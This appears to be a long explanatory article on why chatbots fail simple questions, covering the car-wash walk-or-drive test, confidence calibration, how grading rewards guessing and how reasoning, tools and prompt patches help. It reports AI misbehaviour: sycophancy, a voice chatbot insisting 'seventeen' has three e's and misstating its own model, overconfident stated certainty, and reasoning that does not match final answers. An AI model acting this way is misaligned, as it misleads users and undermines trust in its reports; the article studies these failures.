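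Some of the right answers came with reasoning that had nothing to do with the car. Perplexity's Sonar first answered "drive" because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the ten later runs, it gave the same reasoning but answered "walk" every time.

Many people said that humans would get the question wrong too, so Opper arranged a survey with Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements. Of 10,000 people who saw the same question with the same two options, 71.5% chose "drive". The figure comes from two companies that sell AI services, and the post reporting it also promotes Opper's products and omits how Rapidata recruited the participants. Still, the figure is evidence against the post's claim that any human instinctively knows the answer.

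Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5 was about as reliable as the average person, but the two figures measure different things. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 because its answer changed between identical requests, whereas the 71.5% comes from different people who each answered once. Most of those people would probably give the same answer if asked again.

The survey also helps us judge whether the wording is fair. The 28.5% who chose "walk" surely know that a car wash needs a car, but they probably answered quickly or misread the question. The wording encourages this because it gives the distance, leaves out where the car is, and presents walking as a sensible option. With only two choices, respondents could not ask what the user meant. The question is therefore a poor test of whether a person or a model knows how car washes work, but a reasonable test of whether a model checks its advice against the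 user's stated goal. The four chatbots in the original post failed that test when they were free to write whatever they liked.

### Does the distance or the purpose decide?

Li and colleagues measured how the distance affects the answer in seven downloadable models. They used 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and calculated a score for each distance d:

s(d) = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

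A positive score means the model favors walking. For comparison, the same models were asked about a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near and driving makes sense if it is far. If a model's answer depended on getting the car to the car wash, its car wash score would be negative at every distance.

In all seven models, the car wash score instead fell with distance along much the same curve as the coffee shop score:

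s for the car wash ≈ s for the coffee shop + δ

Here δ is a roughly constant shift towards driving, which averaged between −2.0 and −10.1 depending on the model. The purpose of the trip therefore affected the answer, but only as one influence alongside the distance. In six models, the shift was too small to outweigh the preference for walking short distances, so they switched to "drive" only at a distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

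The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, gave driving as the more probable answer for the car wash at every distance, but its score followed the same kind of curve. Even for coffee 10 metres away, its score of 0.9 makes walking only about 2.5 times as probable as driving. Its shift of −2.5 divides that ratio by about 12, so driving becomes the more probable answer for the car wash. Someone who asked only the original question would have concluded that this model understood the problem.

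Less precise tests suggest that the pattern extends to other everyday choices. As Li and colleagues weakened the misleading detail, accuracy across 14 models and 19 situations rose from 70% to 84%. Models probably learned to link short distances with walking from the many texts that recommend it, but none of these experiments traced the preference to training data.

### Right for the wrong reason

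A model that always recommends driving would pass the car wash test. To detect such models, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit reverses the right answer. For example, one edit replaces a couch with a lamp, which is easy to carry. They kept a pair only if at least four of five human raters agreed on each version, which answers much of the objection that the wording is unfair.

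The table shows how often some of the ten models chose the more demanding option, such as driving. A perfect model would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second.

| | When it was necessary | When it was not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 83 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
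| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 points |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 points |

The researchers call the last column selectivity. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the raters, and that comparison is uncertain because the raters' agreement determined which pairs stayed in the test. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement that applied, but it often acted on one that did not. Across all 100 pairs, each of the ten models made the second kind of mistake more often than the first. Scoring only the versions in which the demanding option was necessary would make every model look better than scoring both versions.

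The ten models still did worse when something had to be physically present at the destination. Together, they chose the necessary option 73% of the time in these cases, compared with 92 to 100% for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, they chose "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

### Knowing about the problem and ignoring it

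In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) looked at whether models lack the relevant knowledge or fail to use it. They wrote 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out, such as filling an electric car at a petrol station or carrying water in a slotted spoon. Each request included prices, times or distances that made it look like a calculation problem.

Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, but it recognised the problem and declined to produce a plan only 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time and MiniMax-M2.7 8.8%. The models did worse on requests that contained more numbers. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers rewrote the requests until a strong model failed them and kept the most misleading ones.

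In some cases a model pointed out the problem and then gave the plan anyway. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. More than 90% of the replies were correct. They conclude that the models have the knowledge but the framing of the task suppresses it.

That is convincing for these cases, where the models clearly had the knowledge because they had already mentioned the problem. But the test doesn't cover responses that never mentioned the problem, which made up 31% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers. Those might also reflect unused knowledge, but the experiment can't confirm it.

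### Can a better prompt fix it?

A prompt that makes the model state its goal first can change the answer to the car wash question. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of several sets of instructions, with the distance set at 100 metres. With no instructions, Claude never recommended driving. It recommended driving 6 times out of 20 when told that the user was at home and the car was in the driveway, and 17 times out of 20 when told to set out the situation, task, action and result, in that order.

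The task step seems to have made the difference. In all 17 right answers, Claude described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three wrong ones it focused on getting the person there. Once Claude had mentioned moving the car, those words became part of the input for the rest of its answer.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, then tried the same instructions on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instructions alone produced the right answer 100 times out of 100. Inside the much longer prompt of an interview-coaching product, they produced it 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 times out of 20 with another. The longer prompt included instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encouraged Claude to give its answer first. One reply began "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly explained that the car had to be there.

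Jo attributes the failure to this reversed order, a plausible explanation for a system that writes one token at a time. But the longer prompt differed in many other ways, including telling Claude to act as a job candidate, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the order. It also did not test Sonnet 4.6 without the step-by-step instructions, so it can't show how much they helped the newer model.

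Results from larger tests appear to conflict. Wu and colleagues found that a short instruction to check whether a task is possible helped both models they tested. Li and colleagues tested three prompts on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, by about 4 points.

The difference may come from what each test could detect. Every request in Wu and colleagues' test contained a trap, so a prompt that made a model treat every request as a trap would look like an improvement. Li and colleagues' pairs would reveal this problem. When they told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most obvious resource was missing, it did no better on questions with a hidden requirement, but it wrongly applied such a requirement 31 percentage points more often when there was none. Jo used only the original question, so the step-by-step instructions could also have succeeded partly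 by making driving a more likely answer in general.

### The newest models

Li and colleagues tested versions of the models available in July 2026. The newest models Wu and colleagues tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April. Neither study covers GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so it is unclear how often those three make the same mistakes.

Asking newer models the original question would not be a conclusive test, because it has been widely shared online since February 2026 and they may have learned the answer from their training text, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have done with the riddle about Alice. It would be better to ask each model both about washing the car and about buying a gift card at the same car wash, where walking is the sensible choice. A model that recommends driving both times has not learned when that answer applies.

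## Why are the wrong answers stated with confidence?

The chatbots that recommended walking to the car wash gave this bad advice as plainly as they would have given good advice. People call such replies confident, but the word can refer to the network's probabilities, the model's stated certainty, or the tone of the reply, and these often don't match.

At the end of a forward pass, a network might give "2" a probability of 60% and "3" a probability of 35%. Under greedy decoding, the model writes "2", just as it would if the probability were 99%. Chatbots don't normally display these probabilities, so the user can't see how close the decision was.

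If the user asks how sure the model is, it may reply "95%". It produces that figure the same way as any other text, so the figure may not match the probability of the answer. Even when the user doesn't ask, the tone can mislead, because a reply without words such as "probably" or "I think" sounds certain.

### What calibration means

Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often its answers are right. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 counting questions, each with a stated confidence of 90%. It is well calibrated if 90 of the answers are right, and overconfident by 30 percentage points if only 60 are.

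If the chatbot had stated 60% confidence in each of its 100 answers, it would have been perfectly calibrated despite making 40 mistakes, but the user would not have known which 40 answers to check. Stated confidence is most useful when it is both calibrated and clearly higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

A network's probabilities can be calibrated too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a weather forecaster, whose 30% forecasts should be followed by rain about 30% of the time. The paper reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which found that its probabilities were well calibrated when it had only learned to predict text. They were less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.

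### How well do models judge their own answers?

Small models are very poor at stating their confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give a figure near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), which tested models including Google's Gemma 3 4B, stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. It was also 25 to 60 points above the probability the network assigned to its answer, so the stated figures left out uncertainty that was present in those probabilities.

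One reason may be that a network holds information about its likely errors that barely affects the confidence percentage it gives. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports Miao and Ungar's finding that networks represent calibration and stated confidence along perpendicular directions. Garcia found a similar arrangement for counting, where the model's internal count could change with hardly any effect on the digit it chose.

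Confident wording is also a weak sign that an answer is correct. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) examined answers to a broad multiple-choice exam in several languages. When the wording was strongly confident, GPT-4o's answers were wrong 15% of the time, compared with 39% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 49% for the 8-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded sure, while the Llama models were about equally accurate whether they sounded sure or hesitant.

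Larger models do better when asked to state their confidence as a number. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on science trivia, reading, logic and other tasks. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were too confident on hard tests and not confident enough on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long seen in people.

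To vary the difficulty without changing the type of question, the researchers asked the models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to estimate the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For the one-year range, the models' average estimate was 34%, while the real chance, based on life tables, was about 10%. The five reasoning models were much better calibrated than the six others, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 4 points compared with 15.

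One explanation is that a model's stated confidence falls too little as questions get harder. If accuracy falls from 95% to 40% but confidence falls only from 90% to 75%, the model will be slightly underconfident on the easy questions and badly overconfident on the hard ones. This may apply to letter counting, which is easy for people but can be hard for a model. Michael and colleagues did not test whether it does, though, and a model might have learned to be more careful with such questions.

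Newer models vary widely. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including multi-step calculations and questions that nobody could answer without having seen a particular object or event. They scored each answer by its squared error:

score = (stated probability − result)²

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. A program that picked one of the four options at random and always gave 25% confidence would average 0.1875.

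Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both averaged 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. But five of the 15 models did worse than the random program, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and recent model, scored 0.367. Flash-Lite's stated confidence was nearly always either close to 25% or above 80%. These scores depend on accuracy as well as calibration, so a model can do well partly by making few mistakes. Most models were both accurate and well calibrated on the calculations, which shows that language models are not always overconfident, even in arithmetic.

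A model can also overestimate its ability to do much harder work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open problems in geometric analysis, a field of mathematics. The model's stated chance of resolving each problem averaged 62%, which implies a total of more than 50. It resolved about nine (10%), which is impressive for open problems but far below its estimates.

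### How grading rewards a guess

A model with some doubt could say "I don't know", and poor calibration doesn't explain why it answers instead. In the best-known explanation, Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that training on text makes some false answers likely, and that the usual way of grading models then discourages them from declining to answer.

Researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to give the number if it knew. The right answer is one, but in ten separate attempts the model answered two or three. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did similarly badly, with answers as high as seven. DeepSeek's answers varied, so its network had probably divided the probability among several numbers, yet it never declined to answer.

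The first half of the argument compares writing statements with judging them. Take a collection that is half valid statements, such as "There are 2 D's in LADDER", and half false ones, such as "There are 3 L's in SPELL". A language model can sort them if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

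error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. The factor of 2 is easiest to see for a false statement that the model accepts. That statement makes up 1/(2E) of the collection, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/E, over twice its share.

If the model is calibrated and false statements greatly outnumber valid ones, the last two terms are small. A model that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones must then produce wrong ones, even if its training text contained no errors. The result is strongest for facts such as birthdays, where there are 364 wrong dates and only one right one. A letter count has only a few plausible wrong answers, so V/E is larger and the result is weaker.

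Models also get birthdays and letter counts wrong for different reasons. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern that a model could use to work it out, but a word's spelling determines its letter count. Kalai and colleagues therefore attribute the counting error to a model that is badly suited to the task, partly because it receives tokens instead of letters. They point out that DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, counted the D's reliably.

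A finished chatbot could still avoid false answers. A program with a database of facts and a calculator could answer the questions it covers and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors, but its probabilities would no longer match those of ordinary text, so δ would be large.

The second half of the argument concerns what happens after a model has learned to predict text. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a 40% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.4 points on average and declining earns 0. Guessing wins however small the chance. Now suppose each error costs three points:

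guessing: 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4

declining: 0

Declining is now better. If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing gives a higher expected score than declining only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a three-point penalty.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten influential tests in the *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only a little. Developers use scores like these to choose between models and training methods, so they can favour guessing without intending to.

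Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini is more accurate, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. If each error cost one point, o4-mini would score about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5. When the researchers told both models always to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% to 20.2%. Its lower score in the table therefore came from declining, not from knowing less.

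Grading may encourage guessing, but the same comparison also shows that developers can train against it. GPT-5-mini is the newer of the two models, and OpenAI released it even though it often declined to answer and had the lower score. By contrast, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024) found that newer models of that time declined fewer questions than their predecessors and still got easy ones wrong.

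Training on human ratings is a more direct explanation for the confident tone than grading. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hesitant ones. Training on their choices can therefore teach a model to sound sure even when it is guessing. Grading doesn't explain the tone, because a test that checks only the final answer could give "probably two" as much credit as "two".

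### Telling the model what a mistake costs

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but with a penalty of three or nine points, all four still scored below zero and would have done better by never answering.

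The researchers then tried a simple way to reduce errors. Each model answered twice and declined to answer if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, this lowered all four models' accuracy, with Gemini 3 Pro's falling from 71% to 61%. But when the question stated a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the same method raised all four models' scores, with Gemini's rising from 0.46 to 0.55.

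Asking twice would probably have caught some of DeepSeek's errors, since its answers switched between two and three, but it would not catch an error that a model repeats every time, such as counting two r's in "strawberry".

Stating the rule works much less well in small models. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. With a 75% threshold, the models declined to answer 20% of the time on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91% of the time.

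The threshold had almost nothing to do with this large apparent improvement in caution. With the extra line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models decline more often, but they declined 0.8 percentage points less often. They were responding to the offer of a particular reply rather than to the penalty for an error.

Moon found that the models failed to apply the rule even when they were told how likely an answer was to be correct, so difficulty estimating their own chances of being right does not fully explain the failure. The prompt showed an answer, stated its chance of being correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. An answer with a 70% chance, for example, should be given at a 50% threshold and withheld at a 90% one. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means switching between answering and abstaining exactly as the rule requires,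 the models averaged 0.04.

Moon trained one 7-billion-parameter model to decide according to the threshold, but this helped only partly, because the model did not follow new thresholds consistently. These results show that a high rate of declining is poor evidence that a model's decision to answer depends on how likely it is to be right. They don't refute Kalai and colleagues, whose four much larger models did respond to the stated penalty.

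Even a model that followed the rule perfectly would need a good estimate of its own accuracy. If it gives the wrong letter count a probability of 95%, a 75% threshold won't stop it from answering. Kalai and colleagues also accept that users rarely state a threshold, and that sorting replies into right, wrong and declined doesn't account for useful answers such as "I would guess two".

### What happens when a user objects

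Users who suspect a mistake often say so. Ideally, the model would then recheck its answer and change it only if it found an error, but chatbots can drop a right answer or defend a wrong one.

Researchers call giving way to the user sycophancy. Human ratings may again be part of the cause. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that raters prefer replies that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree whether or not the user is right. Just making models change their answers more readily would not help. Suppose a model gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right and always switches when the user objects. If a user objected to every answer, the model would end up right only 20% of the time.

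The "seventeen" video shows a chatbot making the opposite mistake. Husk posted it on 13 September 2026, and Landymore describes the conversation. ChatGPT's voice mode told Husk that its underlying model, GPT-6, was "pretty much" the smartest one available. It then spelled "seventeen" aloud correctly but said it had three e's. Husk said there were four. The chatbot replied that it had said three and that the answer was three. When Husk objected again, it said the answer was "still three".

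Husk pointed out about five times that the chatbot had just spelled the word with four e's. The chatbot then said "Alright" and fell silent. When Husk asked whether that meant it agreed, it said no and again answered three.

The chatbot had already spelled out the word, so a missing spelling can't explain why it kept to its answer. Its earlier replies may have reinforced the error, since each "three" became part of the text it was continuing and could make another "three" more likely. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether this happened. The chatbot was also wrong when it said it was running on GPT-6, much as Claude was wrong about how it had added 36 and 59.

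An OpenAI employee told Husk that an older model, GPT-Live-1, had answered without passing the question to a stronger one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) had announced GPT-Live-1 only two months earlier, on 8 July, as the company's smartest voice model yet.

GPT-Live-1 can listen and speak at the same time, and it decides many times a second whether to talk, wait or call a tool. OpenAI designed it to keep the conversation going while a stronger model handles questions that need a web search, deeper reasoning or more complex work. At launch this model was GPT-5.5, and OpenAI planned to replace it as newer ones came out.

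Counting the e's in "seventeen" doesn't look like any of those tasks. If the voice model decides when to pass a question to a stronger model, it is least likely to do so when it is wrong about a question that seems easy. Poor calibration then affects the whole product, because the stronger model can't help with questions it never receives.

Husk's idea of letting a user's objection trigger the handover makes sense, because an objection can reveal a mistake the model hasn't detected. Passing the question to the stronger model would also be safer than training the voice model to accept objections, since the stronger model could confirm a correct answer.

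It might still not have fixed this error. The employee's reply doesn't show what GPT-6 would have answered, and the stronger model doesn't always reason at length. In OpenAI's launch tests, the Instant setting used GPT-5.5 Instant, and only the Medium and High settings used GPT-5.5 Thinking.

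## Do written reasoning, calculators and patches remove the errors?

OpenAI designed its voice mode to pass questions to a stronger model. Passing a question on helps only if the stronger model works differently, for example by writing out its steps or running a program. Developers can also correct a model's answer to a famous question directly, through training or standing instructions. Each remedy removes some errors and leaves others. The theory of what a network can do in one forward pass helps explain why written steps work on some questions.

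### Why parity is hard in one pass

Changing any single symbol in 11000 changes its parity. A model therefore can't skip a symbol or rely on a general impression of the string, as it can when it judges whether a film review is favourable. Researchers measure this property as average sensitivity:

average sensitivity = number of symbols whose change would flip the answer, averaged over all strings of length n

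Parity has an average sensitivity of n, the highest possible value. Checking whether the string begins with a 1 has an average sensitivity of 1, because only the first symbol matters. For checking whether there are more 1s than 0s, the average sensitivity grows only with the square root of n, because changing one symbol can change the answer only when the counts are nearly equal.

Chatbots run on a type of network called a transformer. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that a simplified transformer can't compute parity for strings of every length. In this version, each attention unit takes information only from the position with the highest score. In the proof, fixing a small share of the symbols draws the attention units to those positions, so the network's answer depends on only a limited number of the other symbols, however long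 the string is. Flipping one of the unused symbols then changes the right answer but not the network's. A similar argument applies to checking whether brackets are balanced.

Real transformers spread their attention over many positions, which makes them more capable. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a transformer by hand that recognises parity perfectly, but found that ordinary training did not produce their solution.

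Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this gap between what a transformer can represent and what it learns. They proved that if a transformer computes a function in which nearly every symbol matters, tiny random changes to its parameters will ruin its answers once the strings are long enough. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps, which makes such precise settings hard to find. A network that ends up with slightly different settings may work on short strings and fail on longer ones.

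They checked this by training small transformers on strings of 4 to 30 symbols. For parity, the pit became steeper as the strings got longer. For three less sensitive functions, the pit was much less steep and hardly changed with length.

The theorem is about very long strings, so it can't by itself explain why GPT-5.2 got the parity of 11000 wrong. Some of Hahn and Rofin's small networks learned parity for strings of 25 symbols, but they were trained only on parity and received each symbol as a separate token. GPT-5.2 is a general model, and if its tokenizer groups digits in threes, as GPT-4's does, it receives 11000 as "110" and "00".

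### Writing down the running parity

Written reasoning replaces one sensitive question with a series of easy ones. The rule is to keep the current parity if the next symbol is 0 and switch it if the next symbol is 1. The string 11000 then takes five steps:

| Step | Parity so far | Next symbol | Parity to write down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | even | 1 | odd |
| 2 | odd | 1 | even |
| 3 | even | 0 | even |
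| 4 | even | 0 | even |
| 5 | even | 0 | even |

When a model writes the running parity after each symbol, each step depends only on the last parity written and the next symbol. There are only four combinations to learn, even for a string of 500 symbols. Hahn and Rofin proved that the sensitivity of each step stays below a fixed limit. When they trained a transformer this way, the loss minimum remained shallow even for strings of about 300 symbols.

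The same method works for brackets, except that the model writes down how many are open after each one. For the string GPT-5.2 got wrong, five opening brackets followed by six closing ones, the running count is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, −1. The count falls below zero at the last bracket, so the string does not balance.

In general, how much written steps help depends on how many there are. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a transformer can imitate any finite-state machine if it writes about one step per input symbol. A finite-state machine reads a string one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. The machine for parity, for example, has two states, even and odd. To imitate such a machine, the transformer looks up the last state it wrote and the next symbol at each step, then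 writes the new state.

Without written steps, a transformer can't imitate all such machines, assuming a standard conjecture in the theory of computation. Allowing a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, such as 10 steps for 1,000 symbols, adds little to what a transformer can do. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows as a fixed power of the length. Computer scientists call this class P.

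These proofs show that suitable parameters exist for an idealised transformer, but, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, not that training will find them. They also don't show that parity requires written steps, since Chiang and Cholak's transformer computes it without any. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) therefore treats parity as a task that steps make easier to learn. The paper lists multiplication as another task whose sensitivity grows in proportion to input length, and Bai and colleagues' small networks learned multiplication only with help from intermediate results.

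A model could also write steps that look useful but contribute nothing to its answer. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in small transformers trained on a task similar to tracking five objects through a series of shuffles, with 60 possible results. Transformers that wrote down the result after each shuffle were right at every length tested, from 8 to 128 shuffles. When the researchers erased this text before the model answered, accuracy fell to 1 in 60, the same as random guessing.

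He and colleagues also tested open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Erasing the reasoning lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences did not lower accuracy, but scrambling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing everything. Shuffling the sentences did no harm partly because finished reasoning usually contains the answer, which the model only has to copy in its last forward pass. The experiment shows that these models needed the written text, but it doesn't show that every sentence helped.

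### When reasoning helps and when it doesn't

*Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) tested seven models by giving them one letter per message and then asking which of two letters had appeared more often. A typical sequence had 40 letters, with about 22 of one and 18 of the other. When the models answered immediately, they did about as well as guessing and gave far too much weight to the last few letters. With reasoning on, they did better and weighted all the letters nearly equally.

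Both settings followed exactly the same messages, so the improvement came from what the models wrote after the last letter. In the examples the researchers inspected, the models went back over the letters and wrote down intermediate counts, and they relied partly on these counts for the final answer. They had to repeat this work for each new sequence, and longer sequences needed more reasoning. When the models instead practiced without reasoning, playing ten games in a row and learning after each one whether they had been right, their answers got worse while their confidence rose.

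Dai and Fan found a similar benefit on a task that involves no counting. Given a history of swaps between four objects, a model has to output where the objects end up. In 12 of 13 cases, turning reasoning on increased the length of history that models could handle, typically by a factor of 4.6. For counting identical items, the typical factor was 1.07.

In Dai and Fan's main comparison of 77 models, reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in counting capacity was zero. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two. Sixteen of the 77 models had run out of space to reason before their counts failed, so Dai and Fan gave them four times as much. With these new results, the median change rose to one item.

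These results are compatible because written reasoning helps only when the model can write down intermediate values and match each one to a place in the input. Every line in a history of swaps is different, so a note such as "after the red and blue objects trade places, red is third" shows which line the model has reached. In a row of identical a's, a note such as "40 so far" is just as easy to write, but it doesn't show which a is the 41st. The model can't mark its input to keep track, as a person could by crossing off each a with a pencil.

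The model can write its own numbered list instead, but it then has to stop in the right place. Dai and Fan examined 697 pieces of reasoning that led to wrong counts. In 247 of them, the model counted the items in an inaccurate copy it had made, stopped at a round number, or continued past the end. One model counted to 1,000 and then wrote that this had been "a simulation of counting to 1000."

In 434 of the 697 cases, the final answer did not follow from the visible reasoning. Some right answers didn't follow from it either. For example, one model stopped its tally at 93, then correctly answered 198. Some companies show only a summary of the reasoning, so the missing steps may exist in text that outsiders can't see.

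Three models also followed long chains of distinct items. Claude Sonnet 5 could count only 89 identical items, but it followed about 300 links in a shuffled list where each word pointed to another. GPT-5.6 Terra could count 115 items, but it tracked a four-state machine through 320 inputs with 97% accuracy. Each link or input in these tasks is a different piece of text that the model can find again.

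By this account, reasoning should work well for "strawberry", because the model can spell the word, number the ten letters and check each one. But the account does not explain why GPT-5.2 Thinking often got the eleven-bracket string wrong. A model can lose its place in a run of identical brackets, but most models can count far more than eleven identical items.

Reasoning can even reduce accuracy on short words. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters could identify palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions. Given four worked examples, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 was right 95.2% of the time with reasoning off and 88.6% with it on. With reasoning on, it never labelled a non-palindrome as a palindrome, but it identified only 77% of the real palindromes, down from 91% with reasoning off.

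Without worked examples, the same model scored 95.5% with reasoning on and 91.9% with it off. Google's Gemma 4 did about equally well either way. Larni and colleagues suggest that reasoning adds needless variation to a task that a model can already do. They did not test this explanation, and it does not show why the examples reversed the effect.

### Calculators and short programs

A calculator or short program avoids most of these difficulties because it gives exact results. But the model still has to decide to call the tool, copy the input correctly, choose the right operation and report the result.

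The first of these steps may matter most. Suppose a chatbot uses a program for 90% of letter-counting questions and gets 99% of those right. It answers the other 10% unaided and gets 60% of them right. Its overall accuracy is then:

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.951

About 4 of the 4.9 percentage points of error come from questions for which the chatbot did not use the program. Perfecting the program would barely reduce the error rate, but requiring the chatbot to always use it for such questions would remove most of the errors.

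Sato makes a similar point about multiplication. A model with a calculator might be able to multiply numbers of any size, but it may skip the calculator for a small product and get it wrong. In a long task, it may also avoid calls to save space. The voice model that miscounted the e's in "seventeen" likewise answered without passing the question to a stronger model. In each case, the same network that is likely to make the mistake also determines whether the model gets help.

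Sato adds that models can make mistakes when they use a tool's result. These results often differ from the text a model was trained on, and earlier research found that models become much less certain about what to write right after receiving one.

Models can also make mistakes when they copy the input into a tool. Dai and Fan gave two models rows of identical items and had them copy each row into a tool call, without asking for a count. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied rows of up to 420 items correctly. Beyond that, it dropped whole blocks, so its copies were 50 to 200 items short. Claude Sonnet 5 copied up to 448 items correctly, about five times as many as it could count, but repeated material in longer rows. A program that counted either model's faulty copy correctly would still give the wrong length for the original row.

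These limits, measured in only two models, are high enough that copying a single word should rarely be a problem. The risk is greater for an agent that passes long tables or logs from one program to another. Dai and Fan recommend giving the program a reference to the stored data, such as a file name, so the model never has to copy it.

Spreadsheet formulas already work this way. The formula =SUM(B2:B100) tells Excel which cells to add, and Excel reads the numbers from them. Microsoft also tested a COPILOT function, which let users send a request to a language model from a cell, for example to sort customer comments into positive and negative. Microsoft advised against using it for numerical calculations and told users to choose ordinary formulas such as SUM, AVERAGE and IF when a result had to be accurate or repeatable. According to ITPro's *Microsoft touts new Copilot features in Excel*,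 the company also warned against using it for tasks with legal or regulatory consequences.

This advice leaves the choice of tool to the user, who can often tell that a question needs exact arithmetic. Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* reports that the function never reached the public version of Excel and that users could not create new COPILOT formulas after 14 September 2026. Microsoft gave no technical reason for the withdrawal, so it is not evidence that wrong calculations were to blame.

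Larni and colleagues similarly advise developers to use ordinary software for copying the characters between two numbered positions in a document, and for counting the single-letter edits needed to turn one string into another. The copying task was the hardest in their tests. A program can do it in one instruction, but on documents of 200 to 500 words the best model they tested succeeded only 6.75% of the time, even with four worked examples.

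### Patches for famous questions

A developer can also change how a chatbot handles a kind of question without adding a tool. Anthropic publishes the standing instructions for its Claude chatbots in *System Prompts*. In spring 2025, these told Claude to think step by step when counting words, letters or characters, and to count them "by assigning a number to each". *Claude's System Prompt* (2025) calls such lines hot fixes, meaning quick repairs to a product already in use.

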